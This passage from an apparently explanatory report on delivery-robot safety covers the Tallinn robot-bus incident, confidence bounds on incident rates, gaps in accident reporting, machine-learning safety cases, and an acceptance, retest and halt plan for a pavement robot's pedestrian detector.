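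Most of the headlines were about the robot leaving the scene, but people made that decision. According to Aaviksoo, the robot contacted an office team, which moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. TLT maintains that it left before the police arrived. Staff don't watch the robots continuously, which Aaviksoo said would be neither physically possible nor affordable with several thousand of them. A remote operator therefore could not be counted on to notice the red light.

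The number of injured people is uncertain too. When the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said yes, and the bus continued its route. TLT later said that up to nine people were injured but gave no details of their condition, and one passenger complained to TLT about their health. Within two weeks, "up to nine" had become "nine" in some reports and "at least nine" in Wilkins's article. People sometimes notice an injury only the next day, so TLT's figure isn't necessarily too high just because nobody asked for an ambulance.

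### What a million miles can bound

Companies usually answer reports of accidents with the distance their robots have travelled. Coco said that its robots had covered more than a million miles before one of them hit a structure like the Chicago shelter. To turn this into an upper confidence bound, assume that collisions occur independently at a constant rate, with λ expected in a million miles. The binomial method for rare events then reduces to the Poisson formula, and the bound is the value of λ at which one collision or none would have a probability of only 5%:

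e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05

The solution is 4.74, so one collision in a million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per million miles at 95% confidence, nearly five times the observed rate. For a given number of collisions, the bound is inversely proportional to distance, so one collision in ten million miles would give a bound of 0.47 per million.

Incomplete reporting raises the bound. If the company learns of only a share q of collisions, the bound becomes:

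upper bound = U / (m × q)

Here m is the distance in millions of miles, and U is 3.00 for no reported collisions, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 10.5 for five. If half of all collisions go unreported, the bound for Coco's claim is 9.5 per million. If q is unknown, there is no bound. Someone will nearly always notice when a robot shatters glass, so q should be close to 1 for collisions with shelters. It could be far lower when a robot bumps into a pedestrian's ankle.

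An incident rate depends heavily on which events are counted. Coco counted collisions with "a structure like this", a category it described only after the crash. In 2025, Coco and Serve together reported a handful of safety incidents of all kinds in Chicago over nearly 30,000 miles. If a handful means five, that is about 170 per million miles, with an upper bound of 350. This doesn't contradict Coco's figure, because the Chicago total mixes very different events, including a robot recovered from a canal and three that people apparently flipped over.

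The assumption of a constant crash rate per mile is also doubtful. Suppose that both companies' robots hit shelters once per million miles on average and together travelled 5,000 miles a week in Chicago, more than eight times their 2025 average. The chance of two such crashes in a given week would be about 1 in 80,000, and in at least one week of a year about 1 in 1,500. More likely, something in Chicago, such as the shelters' design or position on the pavement, makes a crash more probable there than on the average mile. Crashes per shelter passed would be a better measure than crashes per mile.

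Starship's totals are much larger. Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026) gives the company's figures as 11 million deliveries and 24 million kilometres. At an assumed average of 6 km/h, that is 4 million hours. The pavement robot in the earlier example is allowed to injure at most one person per 100,000 hours by failing to detect them, so a fleet at that limit would have injured 40 people. If Starship could show that its robots had injured only ten people in this way, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one in about 236,000 hours, well within the limit. The distance is already long enough to test a limit of this size, but the company's published totals don't include a complete count of injuries with their causes.

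Even a complete count would combine results from different software versions, because Starship has changed its robots' software many times over those kilometres and will change it again after Tallinn. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, says the company has rerouted its robots around the junction while it investigates. This protects bus passengers for now, but months without an incident there will provide no evidence that the robots can read the signal.

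Starship's figure of more than 4,000 successful crossings at the same junction may include crossings on red while the road was empty, if "successful" means only that there was no collision. Taken at face value, one failure in about 4,000 crossings gives an upper bound of 1 in 840 on the failure rate. The true rate of misread signals could be higher, and Starship could check by comparing its recordings with the signal timings.

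### Who has to report, and what the records leave out

In Estonia, the operator of a delivery robot must notify the emergency centre if an accident injures or kills someone and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the report depend partly on the same cameras that may have missed the person. In Tallinn, the injured passengers were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras could hardly have shown them. Aaviksoo said the situation had seemed clear to the company because the bus drove away and no emergency vehicles appeared.

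In the same ERR News report, an official of the Estonian Transport Administration said that its accident database contained no delivery-robot accidents with casualties, but that some may have happened without being reported to the police. Insurance claims could reveal some of these, because an injured passenger who never calls the police may still claim for a broken phone. In Estonia, a bus's insurer compensates passengers who fall when the driver brakes for a robot, whoever was to blame, and may then recover the money from the robot's owner.

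Chicago's robot companies operate under a pilot programme run by two city departments, and the city keeps records of the incidents they report. For drones in the United States, part 107 requires the pilot to tell the FAA within ten days about a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or damage above $500 to anything other than the drone. The pilot therefore doesn't have to report a drone that breaks off its descent two metres above someone's head, and a search team doesn't have to report flying over a casualty without detecting them.

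Independent registers depend on press coverage. The Machine Record's entry on Tallinn lists four press articles and no regulator or court documents, and it keeps the bus company's wording, "up to nine". The register is useful for finding cases, but it won't include collisions that no journalist hears about. A rise in entries could mean more accidents, more robots or more interest from newspapers.

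To turn a count of events into a rate, an assessor needs the exposure, which is the number of times the event could have happened. Companies publish kilometres and deliveries because they already record them, but the relevant exposure for a person detector is the number of hazardous encounters in each condition class, such as people crouching at night. Sometimes the exposure is published but the accident count is missing. In 2017, when Starship had just passed a million street crossings, Delfi asked how many times its robots had collided with cars, and a manager there replied that the company kept no worldwide catalogue.

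Near misses would provide far more data than injuries. A robot can record every emergency stop and every time it detects someone within half a metre while it is moving. But it can't record how close it came to a person it never detected, so operators need a second source, such as a slower, more accurate model that goes over the stored images, and people to check a sample of that model's results.

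Collision records also leave out misses when the person steps aside in time. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 500 people in the robot's path, and 99 in 100 of the people it misses get out of the way. The company will record one contact per 50,000 encounters. If it then starts deliveries outside a home for blind people, where perhaps only half would step aside in time, the same detector will cause one contact per 1,000 encounters. The first record was accurate, but the contact rate was low largely because pedestrians avoided the robot.

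An operator can measure how often the detector misses people by randomly sampling stretches of ordinary driving from the stored recordings and having reviewers mark everyone who was in the robot's path. The operator has to choose the stretches without regard to the detector's output, because selecting encounters in which the robot reported a person would leave out the people it missed. If the robot confirmed every person in time in a sample of 3,000 independent encounters, the upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 0.1%, whether or not the people stepped aside.

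## Combining the evidence into an acceptance decision

The assessor of a pavement robot may finish testing with scores on test images, results from simulated runs and staged trials, and several thousand hours of driving records. Each covers part of what the robot has to do, and the assessor has to reach one decision. A safety case is the usual way to set out how the evidence fits together.

### Claim, argument and evidence

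*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops in time for people on lit streets at night". Evidence is a test result or other record that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it contains most of the assumptions. For example, a record of 5,000 night encounters without a miss would support the claim only if the encounters were independent, the streets resembled those on the route, and the reviewers noticed everyone in the recordings.

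Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building such a case around a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Turn them into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
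3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the machine and test the two together.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so developers can follow every stage and still work to the wrong level.

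### A pedestrian crossing, from hazard to test result

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, applied a forerunner of AMLAS to a self-driving car on British roads. This is one of their requirements:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to stop for someone on the crossing |
| Requirement for the car | Stop if a pedestrian is crossing |
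| Requirement for the detector | At 50 metres, identify people on or close to the crossing |
| Requirement for the images | Miss nobody in more than one image out of five |
| Requirement for the data | Include people at all the distances that matter for the decision |
| Data check | In most images, people are much closer than 50 metres |
| Test result | Log-average miss rate of 29%, or 47% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall |

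The 50-metre figure is based on a car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by 20 km/h every second. Such a car stops in three seconds and about 25 metres, so the figure is twice what braking alone requires. The extra 25 metres is on the safe side and would leave 1.5 seconds for detection, but the written justification doesn't mention it, and an assessor should ask why it is there.

Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't complete the last step, testing the one-in-five rule, because they had no software for following detections from image to image. The log-average miss rate doesn't show how often the detector missed the same person twice in five images. They also judged their public image set insufficient because it lacked British locations, fog, umbrellas and people with disabilities. Writing the requirements down first made these gaps easy to find.

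In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) completed all six stages of a similar case for a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They deliberately chose easy conditions, with a country road, clear daylight and at most one upright pedestrian. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 images and concluded that it met every requirement.

Some links in this case are also weak. The images show only three human figures, so they are weak evidence about detecting anyone else. The required accuracy of 93% comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked in their simulator, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of harm. Another requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete detection function had more than one miss in 2.3% of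 sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit.

### The dispute over safety cases

Critics see this kind of slip as typical. Someone whose job is to show that a machine is safe looks for supporting evidence, and a tidy argument can make weak evidence look strong. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long made this objection, and prefers analysis aimed at finding how a system could do harm. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to the official review, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

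Defenders answer that a good case records the arguments against it. For the pavement robot, the case should record the claim about rain, the objection that the detector may miss people in capes, and the trials that tested that objection. Defenders also rely on independent assessors. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case for completeness and consistency. The simulator project used verifiers from another company in the same consortium and held two formal inspections of its specifications. These checks did not stop the change from 1% to 3%, but outsiders can find it because Borg and colleagues published the whole case.

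The third answer is to state confidence as a number. Herd and colleagues do this for each condition, and one of their examples shows how much the number can depend on the assessor's starting assumption. Their test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. If the assessor starts by assuming a 50% chance of detection, their method gives an expected recall of 33%. The same formula gives 7% for a starting assumption of 10%, and 60% for one of 90%. The method also reports an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reader can at least see that the estimate is mostly assumption.

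The critics are right about the incentive, and stating confidence as a number does little to remove it. Fixing the criteria before testing and giving an assessor the power to refuse approval protect against it better. A safety case is still useful under those conditions, because it shows the assessor which assumptions to challenge.

### An acceptance plan for the pavement robot

This plan is for the robot that travels at 2.2 metres a second and may fail in at most 1 of 20,000 hazardous encounters. The robot also carries a laser scanner that can stop it regardless of what the person detector reports. A miss means the detector has not confirmed the person by the last safe braking point, 2.27 metres from the person. Each encounter belongs to only one class, and the share of encounters in each class is invented.

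| Condition class | Share | Failures allowed | Evidence | Trials without a failure | If the criterion fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright adults by day | 74.9% | 1 miss in 1,000 | Recordings from held-out streets | 5,296 | Reject the detector |
| Lit streets at night | 15% | 1 miss in 1,000 | Recordings from held-out streets | 5,296 | Daylight only |
| Rain, including capes and umbrellas | 4% | 1 miss in 100 | Staged trials in real rain | 528 | Recall robots when it rains |
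| People partly hidden by vehicles | 3% | 1 miss in 100 | Staged trials with moving dummies | 528 | Half speed beside parked vehicles, then retest |
| Small children | 2% | 1 miss in 100 | Child dummies, compared with recordings of children | 528 | Reject the detector |
| People crouching, sitting or lying | 0.8% | 1 miss in 100 | Volunteers and dummies | 528 | Add a low-mounted sensor, then retest |
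| Wheelchair users | 0.2% | 1 miss in 100 | Volunteers in different chairs | 528 | An attendant walks with the robot |
| Fog, snow and unlit streets (excluded) | 0.1% | Robot keeps driving in 1 of 20 | Staged tests of the automatic cut-off | 104 | No approval |
| Any class, after the detector has missed someone | | Scanner fails to stop the robot in 1 of 40 | Restaged misses, with dummies | 210 | Reject, or lower the speed and retest |

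Each of the nine criteria is an upper bound at 99.5% confidence, so all nine hold together with at least 95% confidence. The detector's bounds add up to 0.195% when they are weighted by the shares and every encounter in which the cut-off fails counts as a miss. If the scanner fails in at most 1 in 40 of those misses, the robot as a whole fails in at most about 1 in 20,500 encounters.

The plan takes about 13,500 trials, compared with 60,000 for a test of the whole robot without assumptions about its parts. At two hazardous encounters an hour, twenty robots driving ten hours a day would need about four weeks for the first two rows, with half of the driving at night. During this time, a person controls the robots while the detector runs in the background.

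The saving depends on the last row. A detector that passes the tests in the other rows produces no misses in them, so testers have to restage its misses from development and argue that later ones will be similar. People lying down need particular attention because a scanner beam 30 centimetres above the ground may pass over them, and cameras often miss them too.

Wheelchair users need their own criterion because the bound for the whole robot depends little on the bound for their class. If only 60 wheelchair users take part, once each, the bound for their class rises from 1% to 8.5%, but the bound for the whole robot rises only from about 1 in 20,500 to 1 in 19,000.

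The plan also needs a limit on needless stops. If the limit is one an hour, the robot can make at most 83 needless stops in 100 hours for the result to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit. If the developer raises the threshold to meet this limit, the tests in the table must start again.

### When image scores and trials disagree

Borg and colleagues' tests of a simulated car produced such a conflict. On the verification images, its detector found 99.8% of people within 50 metres. In 25 simulated braking scenarios, the car always began braking at the first opportunity, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before the impact. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed.

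The test required the car only to start braking, so both collisions counted as passes. Better image scores would not have prevented the collisions. The developers could lower the car's top speed, or narrow the claim to people who appear far enough ahead for the car to stop.

Conflicting results about detection are harder to resolve. Suppose the pavement robot's detector misses 10 of 600 crouching people in recordings, or 1.7%, but the robot fails to confirm 6 of 60 in staged trials. If the true miss rate were 1.7%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 60 trials would have six or more failures. The assessor shouldn't pool the results into 16 misses out of 660, because the tests on recordings didn't include the robot's own computer or its confirmation rule.

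The testers should instead replay the images from the six failures through the same frozen network on an office computer. The network might find four of the people in time, which would suggest that the robot's computer skipped images. The other two people might be crouching against a dark wall, a background missing from the recordings. The developer would then have two faults to fix, and the retest would need new people and places.

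Until then, the robot fails this class. Good scores on image tests don't offset a valid failure of the whole machine. Testers may discard a flawed trial, such as one where a dummy had fallen over, but they should write down the grounds for discarding trials beforehand and apply them to passes as well as failures.

### Limits and backups for a weak detector

A detector that fails part of the plan may still be acceptable with extra protective measures, but each measure then becomes part of the safety case and needs its own test.

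Lowering the speed is the simplest restriction. Testers have to check the stopping distance on wet slopes with a full load, and check that the speed limiter works where the plan relies on it. They should also check what the robot does on roads, because halving its speed to 1.1 metres a second increases the time it takes to cross a ten-metre road from four and a half seconds to nine.

Herd and colleagues' results show when to exclude a condition. Their detector found 65% of people in street images overall and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They treat the fog result mainly as a reason for more testing or a restriction. If the 22 people were independent samples, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 45%, so an assessor already has enough evidence to exclude the condition. Testers then have to check that the robot recognises the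 condition and can get off the street before the fog makes it dangerous to be there. They also have to check the robot's weather labels, because clear-day images mislabelled as fog will inflate the detection rate for fog.

AMLAS allows a less demanding requirement for the learned component if the machine also has a second, conventional sensor. Whether the second sensor reduces misses depends on how the machine combines the two. In the simulated car, the camera's detector runs only after the radar detects an object, so the car brakes only if both find the person. This reduces false alarms, but a miss by either sensor is enough to cause a collision. The pavement robot should stop if either sensor responds, and testers have to test that combined rule, including with people whom both sensors might miss.

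A human operator can't help when someone appears 4.5 metres ahead, because the robot would reach them in about two seconds. Operators are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to enter a road crossing. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Testers should therefore hide staged emergencies in ordinary shifts, with each operator supervising the usual number of robots. As with the detector, showing that the operators' failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 independent emergencies without a mistake. Borg and colleagues assumed that a driver would brake when the system missed someone, which doesn't apply to a robot without a driver.

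### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. The simulated car uses an autoencoder for this, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. If the error exceeds a limit, the car ignores the detection.

| Result on the verification images | Detector alone | With the monitor |
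|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Misses per 100 images, within 50 m | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, or 3.2% of the correct detections at that range. Of these, 2,546 were of one figure, a male construction worker. Most of the training figures wore office or casual clothes, so his appearance may have been too unusual for the monitor. Once the monitor rejects an object, the car keeps ignoring it, so one bad image can cause the car to miss the whole encounter.

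A pavement robot should act more cautiously when it sees an unfamiliar image. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes graded responses for simulated vehicles that follow one another and read speed signs. As risk rises, the vehicle continues with caution, then slows, then brakes hard. It switches to a simpler fallback mode when a monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. The monitor compares each of the three colour channels with the training images and flags the image if any channel differs at the 1% significance level. If those levels are accurate, it will also flag between 1% and 3% of familiar images. At ten images a second, that is 6 to 18 false flags a minute, so the robot needs a rule for how many flags should slow it down.

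Neither design would be ready for the pavement robot. Borg and colleagues switch their monitor off within 10 metres because it is unreliable at close range, but this robot may first detect a person at 4.5 metres. Their monitor also examines only the areas where the detector has drawn a box, so it can't reveal a person the detector missed. An earlier version that examined the entire image showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but couldn't pick out the odd shapes.

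Testers should report how often the monitor flags familiar encounters and how often it recognises each excluded condition in time. The most important figure is the share of the detector's misses that the monitor flags before the last braking point. If it flags half of them, it can at best halve the rate of dangerous misses.

### Retesting, release and halt rules

Approval covers one version of the robot, on the routes and in the conditions that the assessor examined. The operator should agree in advance which changes would end the approval.

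| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The whole plan, with new images and people |
| New threshold or confirmation rule | All tests of the detector and of needless stops |
| New camera, lens or mounting height | All tests that use the camera, with new recordings |
| New district | Both recording tests on the new streets, and the shares of each class |
| New scanner or brakes | The scanner test and all stopping trials |

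Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update an AI model without the owner's knowledge, so the robot should not start unless its model's checksum matches the approved one. The tests should also cover camera wear. Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to work with a scratched lens but had no images to test this requirement. An operator can collect such images from old cameras before replacing them.

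Release should start small enough that a serious error in the safety case would do little harm. If the robot's true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, ten times the limit, the first 2,000 hazardous encounters would produce about one failure. Five robots, each with an attendant who can stop it, would have 2,000 such encounters in 20 days. The next stage might cover 20,000 encounters at half speed, and the robots would run at full speed only after that.

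For the halt rule, the operator can count failures to stop in blocks of 20,000 hazardous encounters and suspend the fleet at the fourth failure in any block. A fleet failing at exactly the allowed rate would reach four failures in about 2% of blocks, and one failing at five times that rate in about 73%. However, twenty robots need 50 days to complete a block, and longer if reviewers watch only a sample of the recordings. Some events should therefore halt the fleet at once, such as an injury after a robot failed to stop, or a robot found driving in an excluded condition.

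The robots can also provide an earlier warning by logging each person the detector first confirms closer than the 2.27-metre braking point. The log won't include people the detector never detects, but if late confirmations become more frequent than in the acceptance trials, the operator has a reason to slow the fleet while reviewers examine the recordings. After a halt, the assessor, not the operator, should decide when the robots may return.
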